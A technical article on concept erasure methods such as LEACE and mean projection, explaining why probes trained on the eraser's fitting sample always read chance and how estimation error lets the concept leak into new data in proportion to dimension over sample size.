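# Finite-sample generalization of concept erasure

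## What concept erasure guarantees, and for which data

A neural network turns each input into vectors of numbers. A *representation* is the vector that a chosen layer computes for one input, and its length d is typically several hundred or a few thousand. Representations usually contain more information than their users need. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on representations, can often recover a person's gender or a document's language, even though nobody trained the network to record it. Concept erasure edits representations so that a probe can no longer predict one chosen attribute, the concept. An *eraser* is the function that makes this edit. It is computed from examples with a *concept label* Z, here 1 or 0, and can then edit any representation, labelled or not.

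To make predictions fairer, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, in *LEACE* (2023), erased gender from the representations that the language model BERT computes for short biographies. The accuracy of a classifier that predicts profession from them fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the gap in its true positive rates between the genders fell from 0.198 to 0.084. They also erased parts of speech from language models to measure how heavily the models rely on them. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies erasure to document search, where texts in the same language or from the same source cluster together whatever their subject. Erasure is also used to protect privacy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, considered a hospital that shares representations of chest radiographs so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The same vectors reveal whether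 the patient had a chest tube, which is information about past treatment. A participating hospital could train a probe for chest tubes on its own patients' records and run it on the vectors that others share.

### Linear guardedness

Most erasers aim for a guarantee about affine predictors, which multiply the representation by weights and add a constant. A representation X *linearly guards* Z if, for every convex loss, no affine predictor of Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A constant predictor gives the same output for every X, and under logistic loss the best one outputs the share of positives. Logistic loss and squared error are convex, but classification accuracy is not.

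For a binary concept, Belrose and colleagues showed that this property is equivalent to two conditions that are much easier to check: the two classes have the same mean representation, and every coordinate of X has zero covariance with Z. The equivalence of those two conditions is a line of algebra. Write p for the fraction of positives, μ₁ and μ₀ for the class means, and δ = μ₁ − μ₀ for their difference. Then, as a blog post by the research group EleutherAI derives,

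$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z) = p(1-p)\,\delta .$$

Since p(1 − p) is positive whenever both classes occur, the cross-covariance vanishes exactly when δ does.

Equal class means imply guardedness against affine predictors under any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a predictor's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average output for that class. For an affine predictor, that average output is the output at the class mean. If both classes have the same mean, this output is the same for both, so a constant predictor that always outputs it does at least as well.

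The converse needs only one loss under which a linear predictor beats the best constant predictor whenever the class means differ, and logistic loss is one. At the best constant predictor, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z). If the class means differ, this gradient is nonzero and a small step along δ lowers the loss, so X does not guard Z.

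This guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, even with infinite data, because two classes with equal means can still differ in spread, in shape or in how their coordinates vary together. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reports that a nonlinear classifier still recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy after one mean projection (defined below) on word vectors.

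### Mean projection and LEACE

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d × d matrix and b is a vector. It multiplies the cross-covariance by P, so the erased representation guards Z exactly when Pδ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses that freedom to protect information needed for another task.

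Mean projection, the method of Haghighatkhah and colleagues, is the simplest choice. It removes from each vector its component along the difference of class means:

$$r_{\mathrm{MP}}(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top x}{\delta^\top \delta}\,\delta .$$

The fraction measures how far x extends along δ, and the subtraction moves x straight onto the plane perpendicular to δ. The formula uses no statistics other than the two class means.

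LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also sends δ to zero, but among all affine maps that do so it has the smallest mean squared change to the data. Its general formula is

$$r_{\mathrm{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} Q\, W (x - \mu).$$

Here μ is the overall mean, which the formula subtracts first so that the edit leaves the average representation where it was. W is the *whitening* matrix Σ^(−1/2), built from the covariance matrix Σ of X; it rescales and rotates the data until every direction has variance one and no two coordinates correlate. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Wδ, which is where the class difference lies after whitening. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening. The formula therefore picks out the part of x that lies along the concept in whitened coordinates, translates it back, and subtracts it. With a binary label and an invertible Σ all this collapses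 to

$$r_{\mathrm{LEACE}}(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

Both erasers thus subtract a multiple of δ and differ only in the size of that multiple for each point. Mean projection calculates it from the point's position along δ alone. LEACE also uses the covariance to estimate, from the other coordinates, how much of that position is unrelated to the concept, and it preserves that part.

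An example from the appendix of *LEACE* has four equally likely points in two dimensions. The positives are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), with mean (0, 1). The negatives are (1, 0) and (−1, −2), with mean (0, −1). The difference between the class means is δ = (0, 2), and the overall mean is μ = (0, 0). The variances of the two coordinates are 1 and 2, and their covariance is 1. A linear probe separates the classes perfectly, since x₂ − x₁ equals 1 for every positive and −1 for every negative.

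Mean projection sets the second coordinate to zero. For LEACE, δᵀΣ⁻¹ = (−2, 2) and δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 4, so it subtracts (x₂ − x₁)/2 times δ, which gives the erased point (x₁, x₁).

| Point | Z | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | 0 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Either way, each remaining location holds one positive and one negative example, so the probe can't do better than chance. The mean squared change is 2 for mean projection and 1 for LEACE, which keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first one predicts.

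### The distribution in the theorem

So far μ, Σ and δ have been properties of a distribution, and the example gave their exact values. For real representations these values are unknown, so in practice one estimates them with averages over a fitting sample of n labelled examples and uses the estimates in the formula.

Suppose the four points above are the true distribution, and a fitting sample of five contains (1, 2) twice and the others once each. The sample mean of the positives is (1/3, 4/3) and that of the negatives is still (0, −1), so the estimated difference is (1/3, 7/3) instead of (0, 2). Mean projection removes the direction of this estimate, which is slightly tilted from the true one. The class means then agree exactly on the five fitted points, but on the distribution they differ by (−0.28, 0.04), about a seventh of the original gap. LEACE fitted to the same five points also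 equalizes their means exactly, and leaves a gap of (−0.33, −0.33) on the distribution. The effect is typically smaller with fifty thousand points, but it has the same cause: the eraser removes the sample's mean difference, which points in a slightly different direction from the population's.

Belrose and colleagues state their theorem for random vectors X and Z. If the edit uses the μ, Σ and cross-covariance of their joint distribution, then no affine predictor applied after the edit beats the best constant predictor in expectation over that distribution, under any convex loss. No other affine map with this property changes X less in mean square. The theorem does not involve a sample size. It also applies to the distribution that puts weight 1/n on each fitted example, whose moments are exactly the averages computed from the sample, so the guarantee holds in full for those n examples. It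 holds for the population they came from only to the extent that the sample moments match the population's, and the mismatch is worse when d is large relative to n.

The guarantee covers the sample used to fit the eraser, not new data. The paper's abstract describes a method that "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept", which could easily be read as a promise about new data, especially since EleutherAI describes fitting the eraser on a labelled training set and then applying it to unlabelled points. But a probe that beats chance on held-out data shows only that the moments of that data differ from those of the fitting sample. Refuting the theorem would require an affine predictor that beats the best constant predictor on the fitting sample itself by more than rounding error.

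Checking an eraser on the sample used to fit it mostly tests the arithmetic. The usage example in PyPI's *concept erasure*, the download page for the LEACE code, fits an eraser to 2,048 synthetic examples with 128 coordinates, trains a logistic regression on the same examples after erasure, and asserts that its coefficients are all below 0.0001. This is a sensible software test, but it gives no information about how well the eraser works on new examples. In their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on one slice of about 4.2 million tokens and evaluated on another. However, they used the second slice to measure how well the models still predicted text, not how well a probe could still find the concept.

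In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) define guardedness separately for random variables and for a finite dataset. Under both definitions, the data are guarded up to ε if using the representation improves the best log-linear predictor's cross-entropy by less than ε. Their experiments concern the finite version, and they left its precise bounds and guarantees to future work. He et al. note that guardedness holds on the fitting data "but not automatically on unseen data". Nonlinear methods can have the same gap. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) derives its guarantees from independence in the population, while its training objective uses finite-sample estimates.

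An eraser can also fail on data from a different distribution than its fitting sample. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) describes a LEACE eraser for language identity fitted on two collections of translated text, WMT24++ and NTREX, and tested on a third, FLORES+. A linear classifier trained on erased FLORES+ sentences still identified the language correctly about 50–80% of the time, and almost always for languages outside the eraser's fitting set. The change of collection is a plausible reason for the 50–80% figure. A larger fitting sample from the original collections would not fix a failure caused by such a change, because the estimated moments would converge to those of the original distribution rather than the new one. In what follows, "held-out data" means new examples from the same distribution as the fitting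 sample, so estimation error is the only source of error in the moments.

People report several different findings as "the concept is gone". Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, distinguish equal class means in a sample, the failure of one trained attacker, the failure of every affine classifier, and full statistical independence between the edited representation and the label. An eraser makes the class means equal in the sample by construction. A probe experiment can show that one attacker failed under one protocol, and Jin and colleagues treat such a failure as evidence about that protocol only.

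### AUROC

Most of the measurements of leakage in later sections use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning for pairs. Draw one positive and one negative example at random and compare the scores a probe gives them. The AUROC is the probability that the positive scores higher, with a tie counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr[s(x_+) > s(x_-)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(x_+) = s(x_-)].$$

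An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. AUROC is more useful than accuracy when a concept is rare. In the chest radiographs that He and colleagues used, 1,423 of 19,237 images show a chest tube, so a classifier that always answers "no tube" is right 92.6% of the time but has an AUROC of only 0.5.

However, linear guardedness does not force every linear score to have an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC is not an expected convex loss. In the five-point sample, mean projection fitted to that sample leaves only one direction, and the score x₂ − 7x₁ runs along it. The three positives score −5, −5 and 7, and the two negatives score −7 and 5. Both classes average −1, as linear guardedness requires, but the positive scores higher in four of the six positive-negative pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.67, even though the data linearly guard the concept exactly. This score has to be chosen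 by hand, because a logistic probe trained to its optimum on those five points puts zero weight on it and outputs a constant.

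## Why a probe trained on the fitting data reads chance

The obvious way to check an eraser is to train a probe on erased examples and see whether it beats chance, which He and colleagues call a probe-to-chance audit. If the auditor trains a linear probe on the same examples used to fit the eraser (a *same-sample probe*), the probe will always score at chance, even if new data still contain the concept after erasure.

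### The gradient at zero weights

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the fitting sample after erasure, with labels zᵢ and a fraction p of positives. A logistic probe gives each example a score sᵢ = wᵀxᵢ + b and converts it into a probability σ(sᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−sᵢ)). Training chooses the weights w and the intercept b to minimize the average logistic loss:

$$L(w,b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\log(1+e^{s_i}) - z_i s_i\right].$$

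The derivative of each term with respect to its score is σ(sᵢ) − zᵢ, the predicted probability minus the label. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\sigma(s_i) - z_i), \qquad \nabla_w L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\sigma(s_i) - z_i)\,x_i .$$

Now set w = 0. Every example has the same score b, so the first derivative is σ(b) − p, which is zero when b = log(p/(1 − p)). With that intercept, and with x̄ for the overall mean of the erased sample and μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ for its class means, the second derivative becomes

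$$\nabla_w L = p\,\bar{x} - p\,\hat\mu_1 = -p(1-p)(\hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_0).$$

The eraser has made the two class means equal, so this gradient is zero. Because the loss is convex, any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

Any other probe that reaches the same minimum must give the fitted examples the same scores. The logistic loss is strictly convex in the scores, so if two optimal probes gave an example different scores, the average of the two probes would have a lower loss than either. Every optimal probe therefore gives every fitted example the score log(p/(1 − p)), so all positive-negative pairs tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. *LEACE* uses the same two derivatives to prove the converse, that the class means must be equal if a constant predictor is optimal, for any number of classes.

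Most software also penalizes large weights. The constant probe has the lowest loss, and zero weights have the lowest penalty, so w = 0 is then the only solution. This argument works for any convex loss, including the hinge loss of a support vector machine.

### A separate test set does not help

A probe with zero weights gives every input the same score. It therefore ties every pair in held-out data too, and its AUROC is again exactly 0.5, even if those data still carry the concept. Testing on new examples is the usual guard against overfitting, but it can't help here because the probe has learned nothing from the fitting data.

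The five-point example from the previous section shows how misleading the result can be. Mean projection left a gap between the class means on the true distribution, yet the same-sample probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the erased data. A probe trained on enough fresh draws puts positive weight on x₂ − 7x₁, which is −5 and 7 for the two positives and −7 and 5 for the two negatives. It ranks three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC on the same data is 0.75.

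Jin and colleagues saw this when they audited features from V-JEPA2, a video model, for the concept of whether a hand is touching an object. They note that estimating the class-mean difference and training a logistic attacker on the same sample forces the gradient to zero, and they call the resulting test AUROC of exactly 0.500 "only an algebraic sanity check". To measure leakage, they trained attackers on examples the eraser had not used, and those attackers detected the concept.

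Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) directly compare the two designs in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They used LEACE to remove speaker identity from the speech model HuBERT. In their standard design, they fitted the eraser to recordings of 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probe on recordings of 40 other people, using 70% of each person's speech for training and the rest for testing. The probe could still identify speakers. In what they call the overfitting setup, they fitted the eraser to the probe's own training data and kept the same separate test set. Leakage then fell to its theoretical minimum, the accuracy of always naming the most frequent speaker.

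The proof predicts that minimum regardless of what the test recordings contain, so observing it is not evidence that the eraser worked on them. The leakage in the standard design is harder to interpret because the eraser was fitted without data from the speakers the probe had to identify. Sampling error and the change of speakers both contribute to the leakage, and the comparison can't separate them.

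According to Naowarat and colleagues, earlier work on erasure, including *LEACE*, often used the same set to fit the eraser and train the probe. In that design, the *LEACE* finding that gender classifiers fell to random accuracy on BERT's representations of biographies follows from the theorem. When Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment with three disjoint sets, gender leakage was still close to the minimum, so the conclusion holds for that model and dataset. But for a version of BERT with additional training, they found that erasure failed to generalize, as it had in speech.

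*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 blog post comparing ways to find concept directions in a language model's hidden layers, reports the same effect, which its writers found by accident. After they removed a concept, a linear classifier scored at chance when trained on the data used for removal, and better when trained on a disjoint set from the same distribution. They described this as obfuscation, meaning that removal had made the concept hard to learn from the original data. The simpler algebraic explanation is that, after removal, no affine probe can lower its loss on the original data by using nonzero weights.

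### Fewer examples than dimensions

A linear probe is extremely flexible when, for example, the fitting sample has 100 examples and the representation has 1,024 dimensions. Suppose that n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, so that none lies in the flat surface through the others. Then for any targets t₁, …, tₙ, the n equations wᵀxᵢ + b = tᵢ in d + 1 unknowns have a solution. A probe can therefore separate the classes perfectly under any labelling, even a random one. Given this flexibility, it may seem surprising that a probe trained on the fitting data performs at chance after erasure.

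After erasure, no affine probe can perfectly separate the two classes in the fitting data, because they have the same mean. If an affine score were positive on every positive example and negative on every negative one, its average would be above zero for the first class and below zero for the second. But the average of an affine score over a class is its value at the class mean, so the two averages must be equal. Geometrically, the shared mean lies in the convex hull of each class, so the hulls overlap and no hyperplane can separate them. This holds in any number of dimensions.

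Yet the eraser has removed very little of the probe's flexibility. Before erasure, an affine score could take any n values on the n points. Afterwards, the only constraint is that its averages over the two classes must be equal. With 50 positives, for example, some affine score gives 1 to 49 of them, −49 to the last, and 0 to every negative. Both class averages are zero, but the AUROC is 0.98. Logistic regression does not fit this score because the positive at −49 raises the loss more than the other 49 lower it.

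The single constraint also involves every fitted example. If an auditor leaves out just one, the remaining n − 1 erased points are in general position again, and a probe can separate them perfectly. Training on 99 of the 100 examples instead of all 100 can therefore change the training AUROC from 0.5 to 1. (A probe trained on part of the fitting sample tends to score below chance on the rest.)

When n is this small, a fall in training AUROC from 1 to 0.5 is not evidence about the concept. The same fall would occur if one assigned the labels at random and fitted the eraser to them, even though there would be no concept to erase.

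Small samples also complicate the claim that the probe is constant on test data. Without a penalty, adding to w any direction in which the fitted examples do not vary leaves the training scores unchanged but makes the test scores differ from one another. The labels don't influence that part of w, so it isn't learned knowledge of the concept. The solver leaves it at its starting value, which is zero if the weights start at zero and random if they start random.

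### Checking the code

The same-sample probe is a good test of an implementation. If it finds the concept in the fitted examples, there is a mistake, such as misordered labels, a transposed matrix, or preprocessing that differs between fitting and use. Comparing the gap between the two class means before and after erasure is a quicker test.

A software test has to allow for rounding. EleutherAI's usage example sets the solver's stopping tolerance to zero, but its limit for the coefficient after erasure is still 0.0001. It also requires a coefficient above 0.1 before erasure, to confirm that there was something to remove.

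He and colleagues got exactly 0.5 with probes trained on the fitting images, in all 1,700 combinations of four image models, 85 pairs of facial attributes and five folds. Linear attackers trained on other images averaged 0.538 to 0.554. The team computed the erasers and trained the logistic probes in double precision, with a solver gradient tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰. A solver that starts from zero weights and finds a gradient below its tolerance stops immediately and returns weights of exactly zero, so every image gets the same score.

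With less careful settings, the probe can end up with a tiny weight vector in an arbitrary direction, and its AUROC can be well above or below 0.5 even though the class means are equal. This happens because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same if all the weights are multiplied by 10⁻⁹. The logistic loss is a better check here because tiny weights barely change it.

The proof concerns the optimum, which a probe that stops training early may not have reached. When w = 0 and the intercept is not yet right, the gradient for the weights is (σ(b) − p)x̄. This is zero if the features are centered, but otherwise the first step moves the weights along the overall mean. In the five-point example, one step of gradient descent from w = 0 and b = 0 gives an AUROC of 0.33 on the fitted points and 0.25 on the true distribution. Further training would bring the weights back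 to zero. A penalty on the intercept has a similar effect, but further training does not remove it. Random starting weights and small batches, whose class means differ, also leave nonzero weights if training ends early. Choosing the stopping point by AUROC on held-out data is worse, because it favors leftover weights that happen to match the concept in that data.

Single precision stores numbers to about seven significant digits. The general LEACE formula multiplies by the whitening matrix W and later by W⁺, and the class means match only as well as the second multiplication undoes the first. The error grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations in the data. For the two sets of visual features that Jin and colleagues studied, the ratios between the largest and smallest variances were 9.1 × 10⁴ and 3.1 × 10⁵, so the ratios between the standard deviations were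 about 300 and 560. Single precision could leave a few hundred-thousandths of the original gap between the class means, which is harmless in itself but far above a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰.

**Class reweighting.** A class-balanced loss multiplies the loss on every positive example by one constant and the loss on every negative example by another. This changes the best intercept but not the class means, so the gradient at zero weights is still zero. He and colleagues used such a loss and still got exactly 0.5. The result changes if the weights vary within a class, or if the auditor balances the classes by randomly dropping or duplicating examples, because the probe's class means are then no longer the ones the eraser made equal.

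**Truncated singular values.** When the covariance matrix is singular, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions without variance. This is safe in exact arithmetic because, as He and colleagues show, a direction in which the data never vary has no covariance with the label. But numerical code needs a cutoff below which variances count as zero. If that cutoff also excludes a direction with a small but real variance, the eraser leaves that direction's share of the class difference in place. For example, if the class means differ by only 0.001 in a direction where each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.001, a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.76 from that direction alone. Jin and colleagues instead raised the smallest variances to a floor of 10⁻⁴ times the largest. This keeps the whitening matrix invertible, and the class means of the fitted sample still match,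 but the edit is no longer the smallest possible.

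## How errors in the estimated class means become leakage

As in the five-point example, an eraser fitted to a finite sample leaves part of the true difference between class means in new data. A short calculation gives the size of that part from the dimension d, the number of examples per class and the strength of the concept.

### The part of the difference that survives

Let δ be the true difference of class means and δ̂ = δ + ξ the estimate from the fitting sample, where ξ is the estimation error. Mean projection and LEACE both map x to Px + b, where P sends only multiples of δ̂ to zero. A linear probe with weights w ranks the erased vectors exactly as the weights Pᵀw rank the original vectors. The possible values of Pᵀw are exactly the vectors orthogonal to δ̂, so the best linear attacker has the same scores to choose from after either eraser. In the five-point example, the two erasers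 left different gaps between the class means, but x₂ − 7x₁ was the only score available after either one, up to scaling.

The calculation can therefore use whichever coordinates are convenient. The simplest are whitened coordinates, with the whitening based on the true covariance within the classes instead of the overall covariance. (What happens when an eraser has to estimate a covariance is the subject of the next section.) Each class then has variance one in every direction, so the mean of np positives has variance 1/(np) in each coordinate, and the mean of n(1 − p) negatives has variance 1/(n(1 − p)). The two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

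$$\mathrm{Var}(\xi_j) = \frac{1}{np} + \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{1}{np(1-p)} .$$

Write P̂ for the orthogonal projection onto the line through δ̂. Erasure turns the true difference δ into (I − P̂)δ. Since it sends δ + ξ to zero,

$$(I-\hat P)\,\delta = -(I-\hat P)\,\xi .$$

The residual mean difference is thus the image of the estimation error, with its sign reversed.

To find its length, let Δ be the length of δ, and split ξ into one component along δ and d − 1 components perpendicular to it. The component along δ makes the estimate a little too long or too short, which does no harm, because projection depends only on direction. The perpendicular components tilt the estimate. Their total squared length is on average

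$$\tau = \frac{d-1}{np(1-p)} .$$

The true difference and the perpendicular error are the two shorter sides of a right triangle, and the estimate is approximately its hypotenuse. The angle θ between δ and δ̂ then satisfies sin²θ ≈ τ/(Δ² + τ). Projection leaves a piece of δ with length Δ sin θ, so the squared length of the residual mean difference is

$$R \approx \frac{\Delta^2\,\tau}{\Delta^2+\tau}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{1}{R} \approx \frac{1}{\Delta^2}+\frac{1}{\tau} .$$

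This formula replaces a random squared length with its average. For normal data, the squared length typically differs from that average by a fraction √(2/(d − 1)), which is 5% when d = 768, so two samples of the same size leave nearly the same amount. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, has a similar property. *Principal component error in high-dimensional factor models* (2026) considers a fixed number of observations and a growing number of variables. In that limit, the squared sine of the angle between an estimated principal direction and the space of the true ones converges to 1/(1 + SNR), where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio proportional to the number of observations. The expression for sin²θ above has the same form, with Δ²/τ as the signal-to-noise ratio.

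It remains to convert R into an AUROC. Suppose that each class is normally distributed. In whitened coordinates a score with weights of length one has standard deviation one in each class, and it separates the class means furthest when the weights point along the residual difference. The gap is then √R. The difference between the scores of a random positive and a random negative is normal with mean √R and variance 2, and the AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

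$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{R/2}\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. No linear attacker can do better on average over new data. An attacker who has to learn the residual direction from a limited sample will do worse.

### Why a stronger concept does not leak more

R is smaller than both Δ² and τ, but at least half of the smaller one. If the fitting sample is so small that τ is much larger than Δ², R is close to Δ², because the estimated direction is mostly noise and projecting it out hardly affects the concept. If the sample is large enough that τ is much smaller than Δ², R is close to τ, which does not depend on Δ.

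The part of the concept left after erasure stays the same size as the concept gets stronger, even though the eraser has more to remove. Sampling error moves the tip of the estimated vector sideways by about √τ, however long the vector is, so doubling Δ halves the angle between the estimated and true directions. The leftover part is roughly Δ times this angle, so it doesn't change.

He and colleagues derive this strong-concept case in an appendix, using an order-of-magnitude argument. They conclude that the squared residual is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), which scales with d/n for a given class balance. They also give the corresponding AUROC, Φ(√(τ/2)), as a rough upper reference for a linear attacker. This value overstates leakage when the sample is small. With 768 dimensions and 100 balanced examples, it exceeds 0.999, even for a concept that a probe could detect with an AUROC of only 0.92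 before erasure. The full formula for R avoids this problem because R can't exceed Δ².

The d in d/n counts every direction in which the data vary, including those with tiny variance. Representations often have most of their variance in a few directions, but this doesn't make the effective dimension smaller for the best linear attacker. Whitening gives all directions the same variance, and the sampling error is then equally large in each. A direction with a small standard deviation contributes a small error in raw units, but the attacker can give it a large weight. Attackers that penalize large weights or have few training examples can't exploit such directions as well, so leakage measured with them may be lower.

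### A worked example

If a representation has d = 768, the fitting sample is balanced, and the class means differ by Δ = 2 within-class standard deviations, the best linear attacker has an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 before erasure. Because the classes are balanced, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so τ = 4 × 767/n = 3,068/n.

With n = 1,000, τ is 3.07 and R = 4 × 3.07/(4 + 3.07) = 1.74. Erasure removes only 57% of the squared difference, and the AUROC is Φ(√0.87) = 0.82. With n = 10,000, τ is 0.307, R is 0.285 and the AUROC is 0.65. The table below repeats the calculation for other sample sizes and for a weaker and a stronger concept.

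| Fitting sample n | Squared difference left, Δ = 2 | AUROC, Δ = 1 | AUROC, Δ = 2 | AUROC, Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 43% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 7.1% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The three concepts start far apart, yet from 10,000 examples onwards the leakage is nearly the same for all of them.

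With ten thousand examples, the standard error of each estimated coordinate is 0.02, or 1% of the length of δ. But 767 such errors together have a length of about 0.55, more than a quarter of that length, and a linear attacker can combine them all.

Leakage also falls slowly. Near chance, Φ(√(R/2)) exceeds 0.5 by about √(R/4π). Reaching an AUROC of 0.5 + ε for a strong concept therefore takes roughly

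$$n \approx \frac{d-1}{4\pi\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, and halving the excess over chance takes four times as many. For balanced classes this works out at about 130 examples per dimension for an AUROC of 0.55 and 3,200 per dimension for 0.51. With d = 768, the second target needs about 2.4 million labelled examples. With d = 4,096 it needs 13 million.

The eraser removes half of the squared difference when τ = Δ². In this example that happens at n = 767, which is about one example per dimension. The AUROC is then Φ(1) = 0.84, so a concept of this strength is still easy to detect.

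Projecting out the true δ would bring every AUROC in the table to 0.5, so this leakage does not imply that the concept is hard to remove in principle. To isolate the effect of estimation error, Jin and colleagues built an artificial dataset where the concept can be removed this way, in which one known coordinate out of 1,024 determines the label.

### The rarer class sets the effective sample size

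The calculation depends on the sample only through np(1 − p), which equals n₁n₀/n when there are n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. Since τ therefore equals (d − 1)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), it depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, τ is about the same as with 198 examples of each class, so a sample of 10,000 gives the accuracy of a balanced sample of 396.

The chest radiographs from the first section are a realistic case: 1,423 images show a chest tube and 17,814 do not. For d = 768, fitting on a sample of this size gives τ = 0.58, so the best linear attacker would have an AUROC of about 0.71 if the concept is strong. A balanced sample of 5,300 images would do as well. Collecting more images without tubes would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only lower τ to 0.54 and the AUROC to 0.70. Discarding negatives until the classes are balanced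 would raise τ to 1.08 and the AUROC to 0.77.

Low prevalence increases the total number of examples needed but can reduce the number of positives needed. At the 7.4% prevalence in these radiographs, reaching an AUROC of 0.51 takes about 8.9 million examples, of which 660,000 are positive. A balanced sample needs 2.4 million, of which 1.2 million are positive. The balanced sample is cheaper if labelling is the main expense, but the low-prevalence sample may suit someone who can easily find more negatives.

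The problem gets worse when an eraser must match means within subgroups. He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that equalizes the class means separately among patients with and without a pneumothorax. The same formula applies to each group, using that group's size and share of positives. The group without a pneumothorax is five times larger (16,041 images versus 3,196), but only 170 of its images show a tube, against 1,253 in the other group. Its τ is therefore 4.6, compared with 1.0 for the other group. Setting data aside for attackers and testing left about 100 of those 170 images for fitting, which raises τ to nearly 8. At that τ, a concept with Δ = 2 would keep two thirds of its squared difference.

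### More than two classes

For a concept with k classes, *LEACE* encodes the label as k indicator variables. The cross-covariance then has one column per class, equal to the class's share of the data times the difference between the class mean and the overall mean. These columns sum to zero, so at most k − 1 are linearly independent, and the eraser removes at most k − 1 directions.

Suppose that the true class means are well separated in all of those directions compared with the sampling error. Estimation error then survives in the other d − k + 1 directions, and for any two classes i and j the squared residual is about

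$$R_{ij} \approx (d-k+1)\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right).$$

For k equally common classes, this is 2k(d − k + 1)/n. That is about k/2 times as large as for a balanced binary concept, because each class has a smaller share of the examples. With ten classes, 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples, the best linear attacker would separate two given classes with an AUROC of about 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a strong binary concept. Reducing the AUROC to 0.51 for every pair would take about 12 million examples. If the classes are not equally common, the two rarest leak most.

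An attacker may instead want to tell one class from all the others. The relevant error variance is then 1/(npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), where pⱼ is that class's share of the data. For one of ten equal classes this is 11.1/n, compared with 4/n for a balanced binary concept. Telling one class from the rest is less sensitive to error than telling two small classes apart, because the mean of the other nine classes is estimated from 90% of the data.

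### Sample-size theorems for matching means

The argument so far gives a typical value for one idealized distribution, whereas a theorem can give an upper bound that holds with high probability for a whole family of distributions. *Fair Streaming Principal Component Analysis* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) proves such a bound for a closely related problem. The goal is to compress data to a few dimensions, keeping as much variance as possible without using directions that reveal group membership. The method forbids the difference of group means, and users can also forbid the m directions in which the groups' second moments differ most.

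The theorem is about what Lee and colleagues call "probably approximately fair and optimal" learning. With enough examples, the algorithm must meet two conditions with a chosen probability. The explained variance must be within one tolerance of the best possible under the constraint, and the overlap between the retained and forbidden directions must be below another. If the mean difference is the only forbidden direction, the overlap is at most sin θ, where θ is the same angle as before. The data arrive as a stream in this setting, but this doesn't change the estimated means, because a running average ends at the same value as one computed all at once.

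Two lemmas in the proof are enough for a comparison. The first bounds the error of the estimated mean difference. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$\lVert\hat\delta-\delta\rVert^2 \le \frac{8c^2\sigma^2}{n\,p_{\min}}\,\log\frac{4d}{\eta},$$

provided that n is at least (2/p_min) log(4d/η). Here p_min is a lower bound on the share of the smaller group, c is an unspecified constant, and σ measures how far examples stray from their group mean. The second lemma turns this error into an angle. If the error is at most half the length of δ, then sin θ is at most √2 times the error divided by that length.

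Squaring the second inequality and multiplying by the squared length of δ gives a bound on the residual mean difference:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2\sin^2\theta \le \frac{16c^2\sigma^2}{n\,p_{\min}}\,\log\frac{4d}{\eta} .$$

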